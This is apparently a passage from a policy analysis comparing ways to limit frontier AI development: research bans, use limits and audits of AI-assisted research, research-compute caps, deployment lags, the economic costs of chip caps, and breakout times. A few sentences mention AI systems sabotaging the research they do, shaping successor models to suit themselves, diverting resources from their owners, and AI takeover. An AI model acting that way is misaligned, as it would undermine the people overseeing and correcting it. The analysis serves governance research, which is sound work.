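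The drafters' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private researcher who never worked for the government. The drafters acknowledge that it is unsettled whether the US Constitution allows this. Many more people and companies work with AI than with nuclear weapons, so a similar rule for AI would probably face more legal challenges.

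The ban would also be hard to verify. Governments could interview researchers regularly, but Barnett notes that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States might also keep inspectors out of classified programmes, and even a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove it. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A government that recruited many of the best for a secret project might attract attention.

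A chip ban can recover from some failures because inspectors can seize hidden chips once they find them. But if a research ban fails and an efficient training method becomes widely known, governments can't take it back. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Critics also fear that governments would use the rules to control people, because enforcement requires tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would carry a much greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would compare the ban with ordinary scientific freedom and might find it too restrictive.

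Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

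## What must a use limit cover now that AI helps build AI?

AI systems already do part of AI research, and they do it by inference, which most of the proposed use limits do not restrict. A training threshold was a reasonable stand-in for AI progress when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. It now misses progress that comes from the computation a model uses for each answer and from the work existing models do on their successors.

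### What a training threshold misses

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can check them and start again. A developer can also have it attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of theorem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can tell whether a proof is correct. In 40 independent attempts, the model has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one proof, without further training. Repeated attempts work less well where nothing can check the answers, as with a legal argument.

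Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens of reasoning. A developer could repeat this five million times with 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI agreement's ban on training begins. None of this computation would count toward a training threshold unless the developer later trained a model on the results.

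Models also write research code, run experiments and generate training data, and this work continues when a training run stops. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has modelled a developer delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later, though his model probably underestimates that delay slightly.

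In an earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland calls the result a "software overhang". Developers accumulate better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use on a large model, and progress jumps when they are allowed to train one. Before then, a rival could steal the unused methods.

### How much of the research AI already does

Developers give different accounts of how much AI now helps build AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

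METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks that autumn examining Anthropic with access to internal data. It reviewed performance figures, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

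The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

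Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, had said in an interview covered by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

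AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this that Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI as well as people. If AI doubled the amount of labour and research compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the pace without more chips would take 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more chips, and that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once this growth in compute is counted separately. On this view, limits on research compute would work better than you would expect from METR's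 80% figure.

### The same work for a customer or for the next model

A coding agent that spends a night speeding up a bank's software is providing an ordinary commercial service. If it speeds up its developer's own training code instead, the next model becomes cheaper to train. The agent may use the same model on the same chips in both cases, and a power meter would show little difference.

A use limit that covers AI research therefore has to depend on the purpose of the work, as the chemical weapons ban does. That purpose can also change after the work is done. For example, a company might answer a customer's question in January and train a model on the exchange in March.

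The best argument for a stock cap is that it limits the total work chips can do, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a particular job was research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some reason to expect a cap to have a large effect. The paper models AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon, because it assumes that researchers need computing power to find better algorithms as well as to train models. Many supporters of these limits fear that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, but this assumption rules out that possibility.

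A stock cap also leaves the developer free to choose how to split its chips between customers and research. Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents, uses 64% of them for research and leaves 7% idle. If a cap halved its stock and the company kept the same split, the chips it used for research would fall from 640,000 to 320,000. But if it moved all its chips except the idle 7% to research, it could use 465,000, a cut of only 27%. Few companies would give up all their income, but a government that cared more about winning a race might tell them to.

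### Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most concrete proposal for limiting the share of computing power used for research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. A cap would then shift computing power from research to serving customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen wrote the scheme for companies, but a treaty could apply the same cap.

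First, a company would log every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Answers to customers | The account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange feeds into training |
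| Inference inside the company | The same details, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring of other jobs | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the jobs it monitored |

For inference, the company would also keep transcripts, except where it had promised customers not to retain their data. One agent can start many others, so without the links between jobs, an auditor might see thousands of small jobs and miss the experiment they belong to.

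Next, the company would convert different chips into a common unit, estimate how much of its capacity was idle, and sort the rest into capabilities work and other work, using both AI and human classifiers. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The main examples are:

- experiments to improve algorithms or data;
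- generating or filtering training data;
- training more capable models;
- inference inside the company that supports any of these.

They admit that a precise definition is hard to write and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else. This leaves the auditor with the difficult task of judging whether, for example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning would also help to train a stronger model.

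The following example shows how a company's disclosure might change under pacing:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer exchanges used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies might publish such figures every two weeks, along with their methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects they had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute classified this way actually went to capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the proportion were 1%, the chance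 would drop to 26%. In either case, the auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

Auditors, like treaty inspectors, would have to check declared chips and look for undeclared ones, as Lifland explains. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about research run on computing power outside the company and about misclassified projects, because both can happen without anyone plainly lying. They want companies to explicitly deny both practices in each report. The reports would at first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later part of financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties.

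They concede that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They claim that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows.

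In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. A cut from 64% to 15% would leave research with just under a quarter of its former compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research would slow to about 52% of its earlier pace if labour stayed the same, and to about 23% if AI did all the work and its labour shrank in proportion to the chips.

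They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more lasting, such as the MIRI agreement. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

The benefit also depends on what happens to the compute taken from research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In a case where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers for early safety research lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. Gan's regulator isn't allowed to delay any capability beyond a deadline, so this result is only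 weak evidence against a research cap meant to slow development for a long time.

### A share of a growing stock

A cap expressed as a percentage lets the absolute amount of research compute grow with the company's stock. Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents in January 2027 and its stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown. The table compares five rules:

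| Rule | Research compute at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 64% spent on research | 640,000 | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| Share cap of 15% | 150,000 | 375,000 | 940,000 |
| Stock cap of one million, with the same 64% | 640,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Both caps | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Fixed at 10% of the starting stock | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

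Under the share cap alone, the developer would again have 640,000 chips for research after about 19 months. That would still be far fewer than a developer without limits would have, but it would be doing more research than before the cap. Even a constant amount of compute would achieve more each year as algorithms improved, so the limits in the lower rows of the table wouldn't stop capabilities from advancing.

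The last row is based on a suggestion in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) that governments could limit compute spending on AI research to 10% of total compute spending at the end of 2026. This would cap the amount of research without limiting how many chips a company may buy for its customers. Auditors would still have to establish what each computing job is for, which they would not need to do under a stock cap.

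A share cap also rewards companies for buying chips. Every 100,000 extra H100-equivalents would add 15,000 to the research allowance, even if the company bought old, inefficient chips and left them switched off. A treaty could prevent this by leaving idle chips out of the total, but then inspectors would need to know which chips were idle. A stock cap would remove the incentive.

Treaty drafters would also have to decide whose total the percentage applies to. If the United States held 14.5 million H100-equivalents and had a national cap of 15%, it could use 2.2 million for research, about as many as China's estimated total stock. The government could let a single developer use all 2.2 million, while cloud companies used the remaining chips to serve customers. A cap on each company would prevent that, unless developers and cloud companies merged.

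Equal percentage caps would also preserve the gap in compute between the two countries. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Under a 15% cap, it could therefore use 1.35 million chips for research for every 150,000 that China could use. American research would be less than nine times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer, with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

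### Delaying the use of new models

An agreement could limit which models may do AI research, instead of how much compute goes to it. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe two versions. Under a deployment lag, a developer may use a model for AI research only once the model is a certain number of months old. Under a freeze, no model above a chosen level of capability may do AI research.

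In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human help. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a longer wait of about nine months.

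Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the shorter waits on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland made similar estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Rule | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
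| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project's staff or its model, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. The waits achieve little because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop altogether.

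Unlike a cap, a longer lag applies however many chips a developer buys, and it becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. Lifland and colleagues add that a longer lag delays the point when AI systems doing research are capable enough to sabotage that research or shape the next model to suit themselves.

Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze adds protection in the long run. If one were much easier to introduce, they would support that one.

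According to Lifland and Dean, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block developers from using risky models internally than move compute away from research. He would do this mostly within a system where assessors judge the risk. This approach could stop a dangerous model without slowing safer research, whereas a cap slows both. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training runs and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk.

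Westover objects that a rule that applies only once a model looks dangerous may come too late, and that rivals could steal algorithms from a developer that had never deployed a dangerous model. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve models.

Anthropic's experience supports that last point. In the public version of a report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already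 crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and an evaluator with inside access can disagree about this, two governments probably would too.

A lag would also require inspectors to determine what chips are being used for. Lifland points out that they would have to tell internal work from customers' work and make sure that no restricted model was running internally on any chip. They would also have to check that the developer wasn't using the public version of its model, or another company's model, for its research.

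### When the checker is a rival state

Dean and Larsen's auditors work under the same laws as the company they audit. Managers who sign a false report risk penalties, and employees can expose them. These safeguards do little to reassure a foreign government that suspects the other government of organising the deception. A state could order a developer to keep false logs, and its courts would be unlikely to punish the company for obeying.

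Auditing the logs would also reveal too much, because an auditor may need to read a job's code and data to judge what it was for. If Chinese inspectors did this at an American company, they would learn the methods that the United States wants to protect. The secure facilities and digital fingerprints proposed for workload verification could show that a job ran as logged without exposing it. But rerunning an experiment doesn't show whether its result will help a future model. The two countries might use an AI classifier inside the facility to judge that, if they could agree on the classifier and on what counts as capabilities work.

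Rivals could more easily check each other's compliance with rules that depend less on the purpose of a computation. One such rule would reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues use 70% as an example. Inspectors could look in network records for evidence that the compute was serving those customers. A government could still set up a fake customer that submitted research tasks all day.

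Lifland and colleagues would also reserve about 25% for safety research and require companies to publish nearly all of that research's code and outputs, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the work was really about safety. A rival state could also read the published material and would notice a flagrant breach. But if the research improved capabilities, publishing it would spread the improvement to everyone.

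If the lag applied to customers as well as to the developer, inspectors would not have to judge purpose. They would only need to check which models were running, perhaps by comparing samples of their output with output from a registered copy. But customers would have to wait for every new model, and so would researchers who wanted to test its safety.

Rivals might also need to detect cheating faster than auditors do. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would report only every two weeks, but Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even a few days could be too slow once AI is driving very rapid progress. A cheating state could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Forethought proposes guardrails against such work in AI systems everywhere, but a government that controls its own models could try to remove those guardrails.

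As with power readings, the same percentage error leaves more compute unaccounted for in a larger stock. If inspectors could limit the error to 6% of a country's compute, as Dean and Larsen hope to do for companies, the United States could still use 870,000 of its 14.5 million H100-equivalents for undetected research. A country with one million could use 60,000.

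## What would a national chip cap cost?

A chip cap would spare inspectors most of these judgements about purpose, because they would only have to count chips. But it would leave customers with fewer chips, when companies already can't buy as many as they want.

### What the chips do now

The largest AI developers use their chips both to serve customers and to do research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic leaned towards research, spending $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

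Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 30% of the world total. A national cap would therefore also restrict many companies that don't train frontier models.

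Demand for AI has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and worldwide, when measured roughly by the number of tokens that AI systems process (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). The worldwide total has reached about 5 billion tokens a second. The world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size has grown only 3.4-fold a year. That is about as fast as the total computing power of AI chips, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's sales data.

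The biggest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Worldwide spending will be almost $1 trillion. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes about a third of current US economic growth to investment in technology. His *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) puts the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% with a broad definition of technology, and 36% with a narrower one that subtracts imported equipment.

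A cap that ended this building boom wouldn't permanently cut US growth by a third. Knightley notes that technology spending seems to have displaced other business investment, some of which might return. Companies would also keep replacing old chips. If chips lasted four years, maintaining a stock of 14.5 million H100-equivalents would take about 3.6 million new ones a year, costing about $110 billion at $30,000 per H100. That is still less than a fifth of what the companies are spending now, so investment would fall abruptly.

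Share prices might fall too. Knightley estimates that households have gained $33 trillion in financial wealth since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and that this adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending. Richer households would bear most of the loss, since the top fifth by income hold 72% of US wealth.

### What the present shortage shows

Chipmakers can't keep up with demand in 2026, and the effects give some idea of how a cap would work. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a US think tank, describes several of them:

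- Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips would normally have made it cheaper.
- Anthropic set stricter limits on how much customers could use its models at peak hours.
- Meta decided to keep some older data centres running for longer than planned.
- When sales of the H200 to China stalled, Nvidia gave the manufacturing capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered.

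Researchers with little money lose access first. The US government's programme to provide them with computing power has $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the programme's entire budget could rent about 1,250 H100s for a year, or half as many if rents doubled.

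Commercial users would have more choices. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper models, while companies keep the largest ones for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. It calculates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth with a large open model. The number depends mainly on how much text the model has to read for each answer, which is little in a short conversation but may be a large body of code for a coding agent. A freeze at that level would leave plenty of capacity for ordinary chatbots and much less for agents.

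Rental prices also give a rough value for the chips a country would lose. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use earns $24,000 a year. The American stock of 14.5 million H100-equivalents would earn about $350 billion a year, around 1% of GDP. If a treaty removed a tenth of these chips, users would lose services worth at least $35 billion a year, before counting any savings on electricity. Larger cuts would cost more per chip, because users would have to give up increasingly valuable work.

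In the present shortage, high prices encourage chipmakers to build factories, which take two to four years to complete, and prices should ease when these open. Under a cap, the extra factories would have few customers. TSMC, which is investing $165 billion in Arizona, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory would lose. Buyers of phones and computers would gain, because AI companies would stop outbidding them for memory. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and that analysts expect the market for personal computers to shrink by 11% in 2026.

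Companies under a cap would put more money into efficiency. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that this happened in China, where US export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to develop models that needed fewer chips. Companies would also look to build in countries outside the agreement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and ranked the United States second, after the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay dropped it to fifth. If companies are that sensitive to delay, a ban on new chips would send them abroad quickly, unless members of the agreement refused to supply outsiders, as the MIRI agreement proposes.

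### A worked example

Suppose that chips exactly meet demand on the day a country freezes its total computing power. Demand at today's prices then grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's token figures suggest. The same chips also produce more each year, because software improves and smaller models take over work that used to need larger ones. For this gain, the table uses a low rate of threefold a year, estimated in *The Price of Progress*, and a high rate of ninefold. Ninefold is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which extends to 900-fold.

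| Years after the freeze | Demand (start = 1) | Share met if output per chip triples each year | Share met if it grows ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3% | 73% |

At the lower rate, the chips meet only half of demand after about seven months. At the higher rate, they still meet three quarters of demand after three years. Without a freeze, capacity growing 3.4-fold and output per chip growing threefold would together keep up with tenfold growth in demand.

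Tenfold growth can't continue for long, since after three years the world would be processing about 600 tokens a second for every person alive. Prices would also rise long before 97% of demand went unmet, so people would stop asking for the least valuable answers. The table shows how much work higher prices would have to discourage, which differs from the loss to the economy because much of that work would be worth little.

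Efficiency gains weaken a cap as a safety measure, but they also reduce its cost. If output per chip triples every year, a frozen stock of chips could produce 27 times as many answers of today's quality after three years. The country would have far more AI service than when it signed, though much less than it could have had without the cap.

Greater efficiency may not bring prices down. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points to the Jevons paradox, in which, when something gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

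### What economists have modelled

The most relevant economic models don't directly estimate the cost of a national chip cap. The closest is in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), where AI systems can divert resources from their owners and companies install more AI than is best for society. Cutting capacity slightly makes people better off in this model, because the reduced risk and the savings on installation outweigh the lost production. In the main numerical example, the best level is 14% below what companies would choose, and cutting further reduces welfare. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. In a two-sector version, adding capacity can make people better off instead.

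*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the world economy splits into rival blocs and accumulates AI equipment more slowly as a result. It estimates that fragmentation at about its present level costs people between 0.42% and 1.02% of their lifetime consumption. A strict chip cap could slow the accumulation of AI equipment much more than fragmentation does, so its cost might well be higher.

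Neither model covers a world in which AI does most of the work, but AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does, in a scenario called Plan A. In its economic model, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite strict limits on AI and robots, and faster without them. If AI could do this, even a mild cap would eventually cost more than the world produces today. People who doubt that growth could be so fast would estimate a far lower cost.

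### Different caps, different losers

A treaty could let the stock grow at a fixed rate, or it could let owners replace old chips but not add to their number. Replacing old chips still increases computing power, because the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The table applies the earlier example to four rules, assuming that output per unit of computing power triples each year.

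| Rule | Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in AI output | Yearly growth in the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on total computing power | None | 3× | 3.3× |
| One new chip for each old one | About 1.6× | 4.8× | 2.1× |
| Computing power may double | 2× | 6× | 1.7× |
| Fourfold growth, as in Plan A | 4× | 12× | None |

A cap on the number of chips would give owners a reason to scrap working chips early, since each replacement would be faster. Under a freeze on total computing power, they would keep old chips until the electricity to run them cost more than the work was worth.

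Plan A's rule would not restrict the chip stock at present, because it allows fourfold growth, which is faster than the stock has grown. The rule is meant for a later economy in which robots could build data centres much more quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032, about 345 times the American stock at the end of 2025. Ordinary computers might also need limits by then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, Plan A would cap it too or redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

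Countries with few chips would lose the most from a freeze. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the countries with no major AI cluster known to be operating. Under a freeze, these countries would have to rent chips from abroad indefinitely, at whatever price the owners could charge. Letting every country's stock grow at the same rate would hardly help. A country with 10,000 H100-equivalents that doubled its stock every year would need more than ten years to reach the present American level. The US export rule of 2025 avoided this problem by giving most countries the same fixed allocation.

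Drafters could instead divide a world total among countries by population or GDP. The next table does this for the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, using rounded shares of world population and GDP.

| | Stock at the end of 2025 | Cap by population | Cap by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 million | 0.8 million | 5 million |
| China | About 2 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
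| European Union | Under 1 million | 1.1 million | 3.5 million |

Under the population rule, the United States would have to give up about 94% of its chips. India would receive more than four times the American allowance, though it would still need money and electricity to use it. The output rule would favour rich countries that have built few data centres, especially in Europe. A larger world total could reduce the cuts under either rule. The United States could keep its 14.5 million chips if the total rose to 56 million under the output rule, or to about 345 million under the population rule.

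Governments could also let companies trade allowances, as they do with permits for carbon emissions. The chips would then go to whoever could earn the most from them, which lowers the total cost of any given cap. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways of handing allowances out free. In the first, called grandfathering, each company receives a fraction of its past use:

allowance = reduction factor × past use

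A company that used 100,000 chips would get 90,000 at a factor of 0.9. In the second, called benchmarking, a company's allowance grows with its output, and a company that is more efficient than the benchmark can sell the allowances it doesn't need. Bornstein and Bedi want to limit the operations used for inference, mainly to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Benchmarking has a serious flaw for a treaty, because the total number of allowances has no firm limit as long as output can grow freely.

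Free allowances based on past holdings would mostly benefit companies that already own chips. If scarcity raised rents by $1 an hour, owners of the American stock would collect about $127 billion more a year for the same machines. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so much of this money would go to them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a critic who accuses the plan of creating "state-administered scarcity rents". Under Plan A, governments would auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyses this as a tax on computing equipment and robots combined with a basic income. It finds the tax harder to evade than most, because companies must pay before they build, but ownership stays as concentrated as before.

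Trading allowances between countries would be harder to combine with national caps. A poor country could earn money by selling its allowance, but if the United States or China bought it, the buyer's chip stock would rise above the level its rival had accepted.

### The costs of a use limit

A use limit would leave most customer services running. It might make them cheaper, because developers could use the chips they can't use for research to serve customers. If OpenAI moved all its research computing to inference, it could roughly double its capacity to serve customers. A training threshold would free fewer chips than a cap on research, since final training runs take only a small share of research and development spending at the companies Epoch AI has studied.

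Inspections would also impose costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data centre three months late costs its owner about $178 million over its lifetime, out of a total value of around $10 billion. If inspectors took three months to approve each new site, every operator would lose nearly 2% of its investment's value, including those with no interest in frontier models.

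Switching off chips that inspectors can't check would cost more. A 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and its owner has already paid for the chips, which lose value while they sit idle. At October's H100 rental price, switching off a tenth of the American chip stock would cost about $2.9 billion a month. If inspectors had to keep most chips off until better equipment was ready, a use limit could easily cost as much as a strict cap.

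The cost of exposing secrets is harder to estimate. A competitor may gain billions of dollars from a developer's training methods, but only if they leak. Secure facilities would reduce the risk of a leak but make inspections more expensive.

The largest loss from a strict use limit would probably be the better models that companies would otherwise have built. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, presumably in part because its models had improved. Under a ban like the MIRI agreement's, companies could still sell current models more cheaply and find new uses for them, but customers would go without more capable ones for medicine, engineering and other work. The drafters accept this because they expect such models to be dangerous.

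Governments could keep some of the benefits with a milder rule. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits that would apply only to high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total computation used in these runs, and a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. This would put a price on risky training without raising the price of a hospital's AI service, although the regulator would have to judge how risky each developer was.

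## How fast could a state break out of each kind of limit?

A cap on chip stocks can give other countries more warning than a use limit if a state openly breaks the agreement, though it usually costs more. Under a use limit, the state still has all its chips, so it could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the next day. Under a strict cap, it would first have to get more chips or accept a run that takes years.

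Breakout time is how long a state needs to finish the forbidden activity once it decides to break an agreement. Other governments have to notice and respond within that time.

### Calculating breakout time

For a training run, the calculation is simple:

breakout time = preparation time + forbidden FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip)

The ban in *A Narrow Path* begins at runs of 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, each H100-equivalent completes about 10^15 useful operations per second, so one million of them would finish such a run in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The table shows how the running time, excluding preparation, shrinks if better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year.

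| H100-equivalents | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 years | 13 months | 4 months | 43 days |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 39 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| 1 million | 12 days | 4 days | 31 hours | 10 hours |

The whole American stock of 14.5 million chips could in theory finish the run in 19 hours. No developer could spread one run across every data centre in the country that efficiently, but a tenth of the stock would need only eight days.

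These figures assume that the first attempt works. A state that needed as many experiments for each final run as OpenAI did in 2024 would need about 10^28 FLOP in total, which would take a million chips about four months. The state could shorten this by running small, permitted experiments before it broke the agreement.

Preparation takes longest for a state that has to build a data centre first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale. If a state with a cap of 10,000 chips obtained another 100,000 and installed them in four months, it would finish the run about eight months after deciding to break out, instead of three years. A gigawatt site would complete the run in about two weeks, after a year of construction.

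A low cap therefore gives three years' warning only if the state can't get more chips. The next table compares the main kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the state does to break it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, with one million chips | Switches chips from serving customers to training | 12 days for 10^27 FLOP |
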